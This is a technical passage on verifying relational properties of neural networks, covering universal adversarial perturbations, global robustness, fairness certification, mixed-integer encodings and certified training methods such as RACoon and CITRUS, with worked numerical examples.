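The simplest way to use a single-run verifier on several runs is to bound each run separately and combine the results. This fails on Question A even though both single-run bounds are exact. The bounds are −0.25 for input 0 and −0.5 for input 4, so the verifier certifies neither input and cannot rule out a shift that defeats both. No such shift exists, because the larger of the two margins never falls below 0.375.

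### Each run gets its own worst input

The margin −0.25 occurs only for shifts of −0.5 or less, and the margin −0.5 only for a shift of +1. The separate calculation combines two different shifts, although the attacker has to choose one for both runs. Banerjee and Singh point out more generally that if two inputs each have an adversarial perturbation but no common one, a verifier that ignores the link between the runs can never prove that no common one exists.

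Write mᵢ(δ) for the margin of run i under the perturbation δ. The separate method bounds the left side of the following inequality, while the property depends on the right side:

max over i of (min over δ of mᵢ(δ)) ≤ min over δ of (max over i of mᵢ(δ)).

On Question A, the left side is −0.25 and the right side is 0.375. Neither better slopes nor a complete single-run verifier can close this gap, because −0.25 already comes from exact minima.

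Separate bounds lose more precision on Question B. On [−1, 1] the outputs of f fill the interval [−0.25, 1.25], so the best separate bounds allow two outputs to differ by 1.5, which is fifteen times the true value of 0.1. Outputs differ by 1.5 only for inputs such as −1 and 1, which are much further apart than the tolerance of 0.1. The calculation doesn't use the tolerance, so it would give 1.5 for any tolerance.

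### The same relaxation error in both runs

Bounding each run separately loses precision even when the verifier keeps the inputs close together. In the extreme case, both runs of f receive the same input x from [−1, 1], so their outputs are identical. The first ReLU is unstable, and when its input is 0, the triangle relaxation allows any output from 0 to 0.375. If each run has its own triangle, the ReLU's relaxed output can be 0.375 in one run and 0 in the other, so the certified bound on the difference is 0.375 instead of 0.

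For Question B itself, take the upper line for x and a lower line with slope 0.75 for x′:

f(x) − f(x′) ≤ (0.75x + 0.5) − (0.75x′ + 0.125) = 0.75(x − x′) + 0.375 ≤ 0.45.

No other slope gives a smaller bound. Requiring the inputs to be within 0.1 of each other reduces the bound from 1.5 to 0.45. The remaining excess of 0.35 comes from relaxing the same ReLU independently in the two runs. Question A has no such error, because the first ReLU is unstable for input 0 but always active for input 4.

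With more layers, this effect can dominate. Wang, Huang and Zhu (2022), in *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding*, work through the network

N(x) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ + 0.5x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − 0.5x₁))

with inputs between −1 and 1 and a tolerance of 0.1 per coordinate. The output can change by at most 0.2. For a single run within 0.1 of the input (0, 0), the relaxation costs little: it gives a largest output of 0.144, against a true value of 0.125.

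For two runs linked only at their inputs, the paper reports that the relaxed difference ranges from −2.85 to 1.5, an interval 10.9 times as wide as the exact one. These cannot be the optimal bounds of the linear program, because the same relaxation keeps each output between 0 and 1.44, and therefore keeps their difference between −1.44 and 1.44. Solving the program by hand gives a largest difference of 1.34, at the inputs (0.7, 0.35) and (0.6, 0.35). That is still 6.7 times the true largest difference, and hardly better than the bound of 1.44 obtained without linking the inputs. Wang and colleagues reduce the bound to 0.275 by adding difference variables, each equal to a neuron's value in one run minus its value in the other.

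### When separate bounds lose nothing

Some relational properties do not need any of this. Suppose the output condition only demands that every run satisfy its own requirement, so that Ψ has the form

ψ₁(N(x₁)) and … and ψₖ(N(xₖ)).

Let Xᵢ be the set of inputs that run i can receive, i.e. all values of xᵢ that occur in some tuple satisfying Φ. Then the network satisfies the relational property if and only if, for every i, it satisfies ψᵢ on all of Xᵢ.

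If the network satisfies each ψᵢ on Xᵢ, then Ψ holds for every tuple that Φ allows, because the tuple's i-th input lies in Xᵢ and so every run meets its requirement. Conversely, if the network violates ψᵢ at some x in Xᵢ, then by the definition of Xᵢ some allowed tuple has x as its i-th input, and this tuple violates Ψ.

The same is true of certified bounds. If each requirement is that a margin be positive, the verifier needs the smallest margin in any allowed tuple. We can minimize over tuples and margins in either order, so this equals the smallest of the k separate minima. For example, if Question A asked whether both inputs stay correct under every shift, the separate bound of −0.5 would be exact, and the shift +1 would be a real counterexample.

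When a perturbation δ is limited only in size, Xᵢ is the whole ball around the i-th input. If the same δ must also keep the pixel values of all k images within their valid range, Xᵢ may be smaller than the ball, and a verifier that uses the whole ball may lose precision.

Banerjee and Singh's general definition of Ψ is a conjunction with one requirement per run. Taken literally, this covers only properties that need no relational method. But their verifier targets "at least one run is correct" and counts of correct runs, and for these properties the link between the inputs matters.

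Bounding each run separately can underestimate accuracy by almost 1, because the verifier can count only the runs that stay correct under every perturbation. Suppose each of k inputs is misclassified under some perturbation, but no perturbation causes more than one of them to be misclassified. The k-UAP accuracy is then (k − 1)/k, but the verifier certifies 0. Question A is the case k = 2, where the true accuracy is one half. For properties that limit the difference between outputs, the best bound this method can give is the largest output minus the smallest, wherever in the region each occurs.

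### Product networks

Security researchers use the term self-composition for reducing k runs of a program to a single run of k copies. In *Secure information flow by self-composition*, Barthe, D'Argenio and Rezk (2011) compose a program with a copy of itself with renamed variables. To show that secret inputs do not influence public outputs, one assumes that the two copies have the same public inputs and proves that they have the same public outputs. Standard program logics and model checkers can handle the combined program. According to *Products of Recursive Programs for Hypersafety Verification (Extended Version)* (2025), any composition that keeps the copies independent will do, so they need not run one after the other.

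For neural networks the construction is simple. *CertiFair* joins the inputs x and x′ into one long vector and replaces the weights and biases of each layer with

[ W 0 ; 0 W ] and [ b ; b ],

where the semicolon separates rows. The zeros ensure that no neuron in one copy affects the other copy. An extra layer at the end compares the two outputs.

The product network restates the problem exactly, but a verifier can still compute loose bounds for it. On Question B, backward substitution from the difference of the outputs gives 0.75x − 0.75x′ + 0.375 if the slope parameter is 0.75. Concretising this over all x and x′ in [−1, 1] gives 1.875, which is worse than the 1.5 from separate runs (a slope of 0 recovers that value). Concretising only over pairs that are at most 0.1 apart gives 0.45. A verifier that accepts only boxes as input regions can enforce this limit with a front network of the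 kind Boetius and Leue use, which generates x′ from x and a small difference. But the constant 0.375 remains, because each copy of the ReLU still has its own triangle relaxation.

### The exact mixed-integer encoding

Exact methods avoid both kinds of loss. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, describe an unstable ReLU y = ReLU(z), with l ≤ z ≤ u, using one additional variable a:

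y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ ua, y ≤ z − l(1 − a), a = 0 or 1.

If a = 1, the constraints y ≥ z and y ≤ z force y = z, and since y ≥ 0, the ReLU is active. If a = 0, the constraints force y = 0 and z ≤ 0, so the ReLU is inactive. ReLUs that are always active or always inactive don't need such a variable.

If a may take any value between 0 and 1, the encoding becomes the triangle. The constraint y ≤ ua requires a to be at least y/u, and since l is negative, the smallest a makes the last constraint weakest. Substituting a = y/u gives

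y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

which is the upper line. The whole-number condition on a is therefore all that separates the exact problem from the linear program.

The constants in the encoding affect how tight the relaxation is. *SART* (2026), which aims to reduce the number of binary variables, uses a single constant M, the larger of |l| and |u|. The encoding is still exact when a is 0 or 1. But for the unstable ReLU in the three-neuron network, M is 1.5, and the relaxed upper line becomes 0.5z + 0.75. At z = 0, this line is 0.75 above the ReLU, twice the gap of the line that uses l and u separately.

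A relational property needs one set of these constraints for each run, plus linear constraints that link the inputs. Question A needs only one binary variable, a, for the first ReLU in the run on input 0. The solver minimises the larger of the two margins over the shared shift d. If a = 0, then d ≤ −0.5, so the margin of input 4, 0.5 − d, is at least 1. If a = 1, the margins are d + 0.25 and 0.5 − d, and the larger one is minimised at d = 0.125, where both equal 0.375. The exact answer is the smaller of the two results, 0.375.

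Question B requires two binary variables and so has four cases. If both copies of the ReLU are inactive, the outputs are equal. If both are active, the outputs differ by |x − x′|, which is at most 0.1. If only the first copy is active, then x′ ≤ −0.5 and the difference is x + 0.5, which is at most x − x′ and so at most 0.1. The case where only the second copy is active is symmetric, so the exact answer is 0.1.

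Larger problems may need a binary variable for every ReLU in every run, but how hard they are to solve in practice depends on how many ReLUs are unstable. Tjeng and colleagues verified local robustness for networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs, largely because most of the ReLUs were always active or always inactive within a small ball. When they took the bounds l and u from the full range of valid images instead of the ball, the mean time for the main optimisation on one MNIST network rose from 0.08 to 56 seconds, and the mean number of search nodes from about 2 to 650.

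This test suggests why global robustness is much harder to verify than a local property. The inputs can lie anywhere in a large region, so a verifier has to accept such loose bounds, and it also has to handle two copies of the network. Wang and colleagues report that the exact methods they compared could not certify networks with more than 64 neurons within a day, whereas their approximate method handled more than 5,000 neurons in five hours. Boetius and Leue are more optimistic about exact methods. They note that global robustness was infeasible for the verifiers of 2017, but that later work has verified global properties, possibly because trained networks use only a small fraction of their possible combinations.

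The size limit also depends on the property. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* applies self-composition to a version of global robustness that covers only confident predictions. This requires approximating the softmax function, which turns class scores into probabilities, as well as duplicating the network. Athavale and colleagues report that this earlier method handles networks of up to 15 ReLUs.

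### CertiFair and the charge of independence

*CertiFair*, by Haitham Khedr and Yasser Shoukry, uses a product network to verify fairness. Two people count as similar if each feature i differs by at most a chosen tolerance δᵢ. The network is fair if it always gives similar people the same class. Setting the tolerance to zero for every feature except the sensitive attribute gives the usual requirement that only this attribute may differ. The last layer of the product network computes |h(x) − h(x′)|, where h is the predicted class, 0 or 1. Since |a| = ReLU(a) + ReLU(−a), the absolute value needs only two more ReLUs.

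The resulting query goes to PeregriNN, a complete single-run verifier that starts from the triangle relaxation and refines it until it finds a counterexample or proves that none exists. To measure partial fairness, Khedr and Shoukry divide the input space by the values of the categorical features and report the share of parts without a counterexample.

They also train networks to be fairer by adding a penalty to the training loss. The penalty is an upper bound, computed with linear bounds, on the difference between the outputs of the product network. The experiments use small networks with two hidden layers of 20 or 30 neurons each, and four datasets on income, credit, reoffending and law-school records. The table shows the results when similar people may also differ slightly in their numerical features.

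| Dataset | Test accuracy, ordinary training | Test accuracy, with penalty | Certified fair, ordinary training | Certified fair, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 84.55% | 82.34% | 6.40% | 100% |
| German | 75.30% | 73.00% | 8.64% | 95.06% |
| Compas | 68.30% | 65.08% | 47.22% | 100% |
| Law School | 87.60% | 79.92% | 6.87% | 51.87% |

On three of the datasets, the penalty makes nearly all of the input space certifiably fair and lowers accuracy by two or three points. It does worse on Law School, where a simpler penalty that covers only the neighbourhoods of training examples reached 78.54 percent.

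Another experiment compares fairness near the training data with fairness everywhere. At a tolerance of 0.07, the verifier certified 100 percent of the cases near the data but only 57 percent of the parts globally. Puzzlingly, the global figure rises from 6.6 percent at a tolerance of 0.02 to 66 percent at 0.03. A larger tolerance only adds pairs to check, so the certified share cannot rise for a fixed network and a complete verifier.

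CertiFair's verifier, PeregriNN, solves a single query that contains both inputs, the limits on their differences and the comparison of their classes. Banerjee and Singh criticise CertiFair for ignoring the dependencies between runs and solving k individual problems instead of one relational problem, but this is wrong about the verifier. If it treated the runs as independent, the limits would have no effect, and a part of the input space could pass only if the network gave everyone in it the same class. PeregriNN's initial relaxation does have a separate triangle for each ReLU in each copy of the network. The resulting error slows verification, but a complete verifier eventually removes it.

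The criticism does apply to the training penalty. To get a bound that is easy to compute, Khedr and Shoukry drop the similarity condition and maximise |f(x) − f(x′)| over all pairs in the input domain, where f is now the network's output before it is converted to a class. This calculation gives 1.5 on Question B. They prove that a network is fair if the bound reaches zero by the end of training, but a bound of zero would mean that the network gives every person in the domain the same output. The table shows that the penalty can still help training, but its fairness certificates come from PeregriNN.

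## Keeping the shared input perturbation in the final step

Bounding each run separately fails on Question A because concretisation comes too early. Before that step, each run's bound is a linear function of the shift. Concretisation replaces each function with its worst value, which loses the information that both runs receive the same shift. Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2023) delay this step in *Towards Robustness Certification Against Universal Perturbations*. They bound each run linearly, write all the bounds as functions of one shared perturbation, and then search for the perturbation that is worst for the runs as a group.

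For run i, backward substitution gives a lower bound on the margin of the form A · (xᵢ + δ) + d. Since the input xᵢ is fixed, A · xᵢ is just a number, and the bound becomes

mᵢ(δ) ≥ aᵢ · δ + bᵢ whenever ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε,

with aᵢ = A and bᵢ = A · xᵢ + d. Zeng and colleagues get this form from auto_LiRPA, a software library for linear bound propagation, by declaring δ the perturbed input and xᵢ a constant. The propagation costs the same as k single-run verifications. It also makes no use of the link between the runs, so the verifier relaxes each run as if the others did not exist.

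### A linear program for "at least one run is correct"

Suppose there are two classes, so that each run has one margin and one linear bound. Banerjee and Singh state the problem of finding the most damaging perturbation as a linear program:

minimise t, subject to

aᵢ · δ + bᵢ ≤ t for every run i,

−ε ≤ each coordinate of δ ≤ ε.

The variables are t and the coordinates of δ. MNIST images have 784 pixels, so there are 785 variables, regardless of the number of neurons in the network.

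The program is exact for the given bounds. For a fixed δ, the smallest t that meets the constraints is the largest of the k bounds, so the optimum is

t* = min over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of (max over i of (aᵢ · δ + bᵢ)).

If t* is positive, then under every allowed δ at least one bound is positive, and the run with that bound is correct. If t* is zero or negative, then at the minimising δ none of the bounds is positive, and the bounds alone cannot prove the property. The program therefore proves the property whenever the linear bounds imply it.

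Banerjee and Singh prove the same equivalence with "nonnegative" in place of "positive". The condition t* ≥ 0 means that for each perturbation at least one bound is nonnegative, and it may be a different one for each perturbation. It does not mean that all of them are. (Their theorem for two runs appears in print with a "for all" sign, which would be the stronger and false claim. The general version in the appendix correctly has "or".)

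On Question A, CROWN's default rule picks slope 1 for the unstable ReLU in the run on input 0. The bounds are then d + 0.25 for input 0 and 0.5 − d for input 4, and the program is

minimise t, subject to d + 0.25 ≤ t, 0.5 − d ≤ t and −1 ≤ d ≤ 1.

Adding the first two constraints gives 0.75 ≤ 2t, so t is at least 0.375, and d = 0.125 reaches this value. The optimum is positive, so no shift defeats both inputs, and it equals the exact minimum. Concretising the same two bounds separately gives −0.75 and −0.5. The second bound is still −0.5 at d = 1, so t* can be positive without every bound being positive.

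Slope 0 gives the best single-run bound for input 0, but that bound is the constant −0.25, which lowers the program's optimum to −0.25. Optimising the slopes of both runs together avoids this.

The linear program is not enough when there are more than two classes. With K classes, each run has K − 1 bounds aᵢⱼ · δ + bᵢⱼ, one for each rival of the correct class, and all of them must be positive. One could solve the linear program for every way of picking one rival class per run, and Banerjee and Singh prove that the smallest result determines the answer. But with k runs there are (K − 1)ᵏ choices, which is 81 for two runs with ten classes and about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ for twenty runs.

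### Counting correct runs

Zeng and colleagues handle several classes, and count the correct runs at the same time, with a mixed-integer program. An equivalent but slightly simpler form of it is

minimise (1/k) · Σᵢ qᵢ, subject to

aᵢⱼ · δ + bᵢⱼ ≤ τ(1 − sᵢⱼ) for every run i and rival class j,

qᵢ + Σⱼ sᵢⱼ = 1 for every run i,

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, and every qᵢ and sᵢⱼ equal to 0 or 1.

qᵢ = 1 means that run i counts as correct, and sᵢⱼ = 1 means that rival class j defeats it. No bound exceeds the constant τ anywhere in the ball. The constraint forces the bound for class j to be zero or negative if sᵢⱼ = 1 and has no effect if sᵢⱼ = 0. The program can therefore count a run as incorrect only by setting sᵢⱼ = 1 for a rival class whose bound is zero or negative.

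For a fixed δ, the smallest possible value is exactly the fraction of runs whose bounds are all positive. If all the bounds of run i are positive, every sᵢⱼ has to be 0, so qᵢ is 1. If some bound is zero or negative, the program can set the corresponding sᵢⱼ to 1 and qᵢ to 0, and it does so because it minimises the sum. Minimising over δ then gives the lowest such fraction, which can't exceed the true k-UAP accuracy because a run whose bounds are all positive is correct.

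In Zeng and colleagues' published version, sᵢⱼ marks the rival class with the smallest bound, and qᵢ depends on the sign of that bound. Some of their constraints multiply sᵢⱼ by an expression containing δ, so the program becomes linear only after one rewrites these products. Both versions have k variables qᵢ and k(K − 1) variables sᵢⱼ, for a total of kK binary variables. Twenty runs with ten classes need 200, and unlike in the exact encoding, this number does not depend on network size.

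The number is often smaller in practice because a verifier can first check each run on its own. A run that is correct under every perturbation adds 1 to the count whatever δ is. Banerjee and Singh prove that removing such runs from the program and adding them back to the total loses no precision.

On Question A, both bounds fail only if d ≤ −0.25 and d ≥ 0.5, which is impossible. A shift of 1 makes one of them fail, so the optimum is one half, which is the exact 2-UAP accuracy.

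### Why Question B needs no such program

For limits on a difference, ordinary concretisation can already keep the link between the inputs. Take a twin network whose inputs are x′ and the difference r = x − x′, with x′ between −1 and 1 and r between −0.1 and 0.1. Its output is f(x′ + r) − f(x′). With the upper line for the first run and a lower line of slope 1 for the second,

f(x) − f(x′) ≤ (0.75x + 0.5) − (x′ + 0.25) = −0.25x′ + 0.75r + 0.25.

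These are the lines for the interval [−1, 1], which are valid because x must also lie in it. The right side reaches its maximum, 0.575, at x′ = −1 and r = 0.1. Concretising the same two lines separately would give 1.25 − (−0.75) = 2.

This works because the difference is a linear combination of the two outputs. Backward substitution ends with a single linear function of x′ and r, and its worst value over the joint input region uses the same x′ and r in both runs. Monotonicity and equivalence have the same form. The largest of several margins and the number of positive margins are not linear functions of the outputs, so these properties require combining several linear bounds in an optimization program.

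A slope of 0.75 would lower the bound only to the 0.45 found earlier, because sharing the input does not link the two relaxations of the ReLU.

### How much the shared perturbation gains

Zeng and colleagues compared their method with auto_LiRPA applied to each image separately. They averaged the results over three repetitions, each with 100 random images. The table shows some of the certified accuracies. Adversarial training means training on images that an attack has perturbed.

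| Network | Training | Radius | Separate bounds | Shared perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conv-small, MNIST | Ordinary | 4/255 | 94.00% | 95.00% |
| Conv-small, MNIST | Ordinary | 8/255 | 52.33% | 63.33% |
| Conv-4-layer, MNIST | Ordinary | 8/255 | 40.67% | 52.00% |
| Conv-4-layer, MNIST | Adversarial | 32/255 | 54.33% | 67.00% |
| Conv-big, MNIST | Ordinary | 4/255 | 41.67% | 45.33% |
| Conv-big, MNIST | Ordinary | 8/255 | 0% | 0% |
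| ResNet-2B, CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 3/255 | 28.67% | 33.00% |
| ResNet-4B, CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 3/255 | 0% | 0% |

The largest gain in their tests was 12.67 points, for Conv-4-layer with adversarial training. The gains are small where separate bounds already certify nearly every image. They vanish where the linear bounds are very loose, because sharing δ between runs makes no difference if a run's bound is negative for every δ. In a later comparison by Banerjee and Singh, the method gained between 0 and 9.5 points over separate bounds.

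To check how tight the certified figures are, Zeng and colleagues also ran three attacks that search for universal perturbations. Attacks overestimate worst-case accuracy, because a better attack might exist, so the true value lies roughly between the certified accuracy and the accuracy under attack. At radius 16/255, that range was very wide for an adversarially trained network, which had a certified accuracy of 31 percent and an accuracy of 98.8 percent under the strongest attack. For a network trained with interval bound propagation, which puts bounds from interval arithmetic into the training loss, the figures were 95.7 and 98.6 percent.

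At radius 80/255, the attacks cut the accuracy of an ordinarily trained network from 99 to 26 percent. They barely affected the network trained with interval bounds, which stayed 94.8 percent accurate. Only this network had a certified accuracy above zero, at 40.7 percent.

The paper labels these as results for ResNet-4B on CIFAR-10, but they probably come from MNIST. Elsewhere it describes an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network as severely susceptible to perturbations even at radius 1/255, whereas here the attacks lowered the ordinarily trained network's accuracy by only 0.4 points at 16/255. At that radius, universal adversarial training, which trains against shared perturbations, reached a certified accuracy of 29 percent, slightly below the 31 percent for ordinary adversarial training. According to the text, the order reverses at the larger radius, but the table lists zero for both.

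The method also applies to backdoors, where an attacker adds a trigger pattern to some of the training images so that the network later assigns any image with the trigger to a class the attacker chose. In one test, a faint trigger changed each pixel by at most 5/255. The poisoned network's certified accuracy dropped sharply before the radius reached 5/255, much earlier than that of a network trained on clean data. For a conspicuous trigger that changed pixels by their full range, the certified accuracies of the poisoned and clean networks did not differ.

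Zeng and colleagues propose a different test for conspicuous triggers. They adversarially train ten networks on the suspect data, certify them on 100 images of random noise, and look for a class with an unusually high certified rate. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, this identified the attacker's class for three kinds of trigger. The test is empirical, though, and could miss a backdoor that doesn't produce this signal.

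Computation is another limit, because the verifier has to propagate bounds through the whole network for every image before solving the final program, however small that program is. Zeng and colleagues describe networks of the size used for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, as an open challenge.

### From k inputs to the whole population

A universal perturbation is meant to work on images the attacker has never seen, so accuracy on k particular images is of limited interest. Zeng and colleagues prove that a result certified on a random sample also holds for the population, after subtracting a margin that shrinks as the sample grows.

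Let U(δ) be the probability that the network classifies a random input correctly under δ. Let V(δ) be the probability that the linear bounds certify a random input under δ, and V̂(δ) the fraction of the k sampled inputs that they certify. With probability at least 1 − ξ over the choice of the sample, every allowed δ satisfies

U(δ) ≥ min over δ′ of V̂(δ′) − ρ,

where the deduction ρ is the positive solution of

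(1 + 4ρ) ln(1 + 4ρ) − 4ρ = (4/k) ln(1/ξ).

The minimum on the right is exactly what the mixed-integer program computes.

For the proof, let δ* be the perturbation that minimises U, i.e. the worst one for the whole population. Then

U(δ) ≥ U(δ*) ≥ V(δ*) ≥ V̂(δ*) − ρ ≥ min over δ′ of V̂(δ′) − ρ.

The first step holds by the choice of δ*, the second because the linear bounds are sound, and the last because a minimum is no larger than any particular value. Only the third step involves chance. The perturbation δ* depends on the population, not the sample, so each sampled input is an independent trial that succeeds with probability V(δ*). Bennett's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average of independent trials deviates from its expected value, then gives ρ. It doesn't matter that the attacker has infinitely many possible perturbations, because the argument needs this inequality for only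 one.

The theorem assumes that the k inputs are drawn independently from the distribution on which the network will be used. The network must also be fixed before the draw, so its training images cannot serve as the k inputs. If the distribution changes after deployment, the guarantee no longer applies.

At 90 percent confidence, the deduction is 27.6 percentage points for 20 inputs, 11.5 for 100 and 3.5 for 1,000. Hoeffding's simpler inequality would give slightly smaller deductions of 24.0, 10.7 and 3.4 points. Zeng and colleagues report that, for the ordinarily trained Conv-4-layer network at radius 6/255, they can prove from a sample of 1,000 images that the population accuracy is above 84.73 percent, with 90 percent confidence. This corresponds to a certified accuracy of 88.2 percent on the sample.

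A program for 1,000 images with ten classes may need 10,000 binary variables. Xu and Singh (2024), in *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations*, prove that one can split the images into equal batches instead. The average of the batches' worst-case accuracies never exceeds the worst-case accuracy of the whole set, because the worst perturbation for the whole set harms a batch no more than that batch's own worst perturbation. The average can therefore replace the minimum in the theorem, with some loss of precision. With batches of one image, the method reduces to bounding each image separately.

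### Training networks to resist shared perturbations

The attack results suggest that a verifier can prove much more about a network whose training already took certified bounds into account. Most certified training protects each input against its own worst perturbation and so minimises

average over inputs of (max over δ of the loss).

For universal perturbations the order is reversed, and the aim is to minimise

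max over δ of (average over inputs of the loss).

The second quantity is never larger than the first, because the attacker must use the same δ for all inputs. Training for it should therefore constrain the network less and reduce its ordinary accuracy less. Xu and Singh base their training method, CITRUS, on this idea.

They call a perturbation k-common if it makes the network misclassify at least k inputs. Suppose the perturbation with the largest average loss defeats κ inputs. For any k up to κ, it is itself k-common, so its average loss is at most

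average over inputs of (max over k-common δ of the loss).

A larger k makes this bound tighter because fewer perturbations qualify, but κ is unknown in practice. Xu and Singh choose k = 2. If κ is only 1, the bound may not hold, but then even the most damaging perturbation makes the network fail on just one input, so it is hardly universal.

The choice k = 2 also leads to a simple algorithm. Any perturbation that defeats two inputs in a training batch defeats at least one input other than xᵢ. To protect xᵢ, it is therefore enough to consider perturbations that defeat the other inputs in the batch. For each input xⱼ, the algorithm runs a 20-step gradient attack to find one harmful perturbation vⱼ. It then adds vⱼ to every other input xᵢ and uses interval arithmetic to bound the network's scores on the small box of radius τ around xᵢ + vⱼ. If l is the lower bound on the score of the correct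 class y, and u_c is the upper bound on the score of another class c, the loss for xᵢ is

Σ over j ≠ i of ln(1 + Σ over c ≠ y of exp(u_c − l)).

The loss is small when the correct class scores well above the others everywhere in each box. The small boxes come from SABR, an earlier method that places a single box around each input's own adversarial example. They cover only part of the perturbation ball, so a low loss alone does not certify the network, and a verifier computes the certificates after training.

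Xu and Singh used Banerjee and Singh's verifier to certify their networks in batches of five test images. Each column of the table compares CITRUS with whichever of three earlier certified training methods did best in that column. TinyImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

| Dataset and radius | Standard accuracy, best earlier | Standard accuracy, CITRUS | Certified accuracy, best earlier | Certified accuracy, CITRUS |
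|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.23% | 99.27% | 98.65% | 98.41% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.75% | 99.04% | 95.37% | 95.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.76% | 83.45% | 66.62% | 66.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 52.82% | 63.12% | 41.57% | 39.88% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 28.98% | 35.62% | 24.71% | 26.27% |

Standard accuracy, meaning accuracy on unperturbed images, rises by up to 10.3 points, while certified accuracy changes by less than two points in either direction. The gain seems to come from leaving out each input's own perturbation. When Xu and Singh put it back for CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, standard accuracy fell from 63.12 to 50.24 percent, and certified accuracy rose only from 39.88 to 40.06 percent.

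CITRUS trains more slowly than SABR because the number of boxes grows with the square of the batch size. With batches of five, CITRUS took 1,185 minutes to train on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, compared with 238 minutes for SABR on the same hardware.

Universal adversarial training makes the opposite trade-off, and its best variant reached a standard accuracy of 94.91 percent but a certified accuracy of only 1.51 percent on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255. The certified accuracy may be low only because the bounds are loose, so it does not show that the network is easy to attack. A good result for CITRUS does not rule out attacks that tailor the perturbation to each input, and Xu and Singh warn that it could give a false sense of security where such attacks are possible.

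## Choosing the linear bounds of all runs together

The linear program for a shared perturbation makes the best possible use of the linear bounds it receives, but the verifier has to choose those bounds first. Zeng and colleagues fix every slope by a rule before solving the program. The verifier can prove Question A with these slopes, but it fails with the obvious improvement of optimising each run's slopes with α-CROWN.

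Only the run on input 0 has an unstable ReLU there, so there is a single slope α to choose. The bounds are αd + 0.5α − 0.25 for input 0 and 0.5 − d for input 4. The larger of the two is smallest where they are equal, at d = (0.75 − 0.5α)/(1 + α), so the optimum of the linear program is

t = (α − 0.25)/(1 + α).

The table follows α-CROWN on input 0 from CROWN's default slope of 1 through its four gradient steps.

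| Slope α | Bound for input 0 alone | Joint bound t |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.75 | 0.375 |
| 0.75 | −0.625 | 0.286 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.167 |
| 0.25 | −0.375 | 0 |
| 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

Each step improves the separate bound but worsens the joint one, and after the third step the joint bound no longer proves the property. α-CROWN fits the line to the shift d = −1, which is the worst shift for input 0 but leaves input 4 with a margin of 1.5. The shift that comes closest to making both margins negative is d = 0.125. It gives the unstable ReLU an input of 0.625, and the line with slope 1 is exact for positive inputs.

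Banerjee and Singh's verifier, RACoon (Relational DNN Analyzer with Cross-Executional Bound Refinement), chooses the slopes of the linear bounds for all runs together to verify the property that compares them.

### A formula for the joint bound

A linear programming solver can compute t for given slopes, but it would have to solve the program again after every change, and there may be a slope for each unstable ReLU in each run. Banerjee and Singh therefore work with the program's dual. As before, the linear bound on the margin of run i is aᵢ · δ + bᵢ, but aᵢ and bᵢ now depend on the slopes of that run. Give each constraint aᵢ · δ + bᵢ ≤ t a multiplier λᵢ ≥ 0. The Lagrangian, which adds the weighted constraints to the objective, is

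t + Σᵢ λᵢ(aᵢ · δ + bᵢ − t) = (1 − Σᵢ λᵢ)t + Σᵢ λᵢ(aᵢ · δ + bᵢ).

Since t can be any number, the minimum over t is −∞ unless the coefficient of t is zero. The multipliers must therefore sum to 1, which makes them weights on the runs. What remains is a linear function of δ, and ordinary concretisation gives its minimum over the perturbation ball:

G(α, λ) = Σᵢ λᵢbᵢ − ε‖Σᵢ λᵢaᵢ‖₁.

Here α stands for the slopes of all runs. For fixed slopes, the largest value of G over the weights equals the optimum of the linear program, by linear programming duality. Maximising G over both slopes and weights therefore finds the slopes for which that optimum is highest.

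For a perturbation limited in another norm, the last term becomes ε‖Σᵢ λᵢaᵢ‖_q with the dual norm, as in the single-run case.

On Question A, let λ be the weight of input 0, so that input 4 has weight 1 − λ. Then

G(α, λ) = λ(0.5α − 0.25) + 0.5(1 − λ) − |λα − (1 − λ)|.

With a weight of 1 on either input, G is the separate bound for that input, −0.25 − 0.5α or −0.5. For a given slope, the best weight is λ = 1/(1 + α), which makes the expression inside the absolute value zero. G is then (α − 0.25)/(1 + α), and the linear program gives the same value. With slope 1 and equal weights, G is 0.375.

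### Gradient steps on slopes and weights

Because G is an explicit formula, a verifier can differentiate it with respect to every slope and weight and move uphill. RACoon keeps the slopes within their valid range in the same way as α-CROWN. For the weights it uses a substitution,

λᵢ = s(xᵢ)/Σⱼ s(xⱼ),

where s is the sigmoid function, which maps every real number to one between 0 and 1. The xᵢ can then take any real values, and the weights still sum to 1. Banerjee and Singh run 20 steps of Adam, a standard variant of gradient descent, for each set of runs.

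On Question A, α-CROWN ended at slope 0, where equal weights give G = −0.375. As long as λ(1 + α) is at most 1, G = λ(1.5α + 0.25) − 0.5, so its derivative at this starting point is 0.75 in α and 0.25 in λ. A step of size 0.5 on both (changing λ directly, without the substitution) gives α = 0.375 and λ = 0.625, and raises G to about 0.008. This is far below 0.375, but it is positive, which proves that no shift defeats both inputs.

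A second step of the same size overshoots. It takes the slope to about 0.84 and the weight to its limit of 1, and G falls to −0.67. The proof from the first step still stands, since every value of G along the way is a certified bound. Slopes between 0 and 1 give valid linear bounds in every run, so for each allowed δ

Σᵢ λᵢ(aᵢ · δ + bᵢ) ≤ Σᵢ λᵢmᵢ(δ) ≤ max over i of mᵢ(δ).

The last inequality holds because a weighted average cannot exceed the largest of the numbers it averages. Taking the minimum over δ on both sides shows that G never exceeds the quantity of interest. A verifier can therefore stop gradient ascent at any point and keep the best value found so far. Gradient ascent does not have to reach the global maximum, which would be hard to guarantee because G contains products of slopes and weights and is not concave.

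### Bounding a weighted average of the margins

The chain of inequalities also explains what G measures. The weighted average of the margins is a linear function of the runs' outputs, so one can treat it as a single output of the product network and apply α-CROWN to it, with the weights as additional variables. The shared perturbation is the input. For Question A, the average of the two margins is

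(f(d) + f(4 + d))/2,

which equals 0.375 for every d from −0.5 to 1 and is larger below −0.5. The two margins individually change with d, but their changes cancel.

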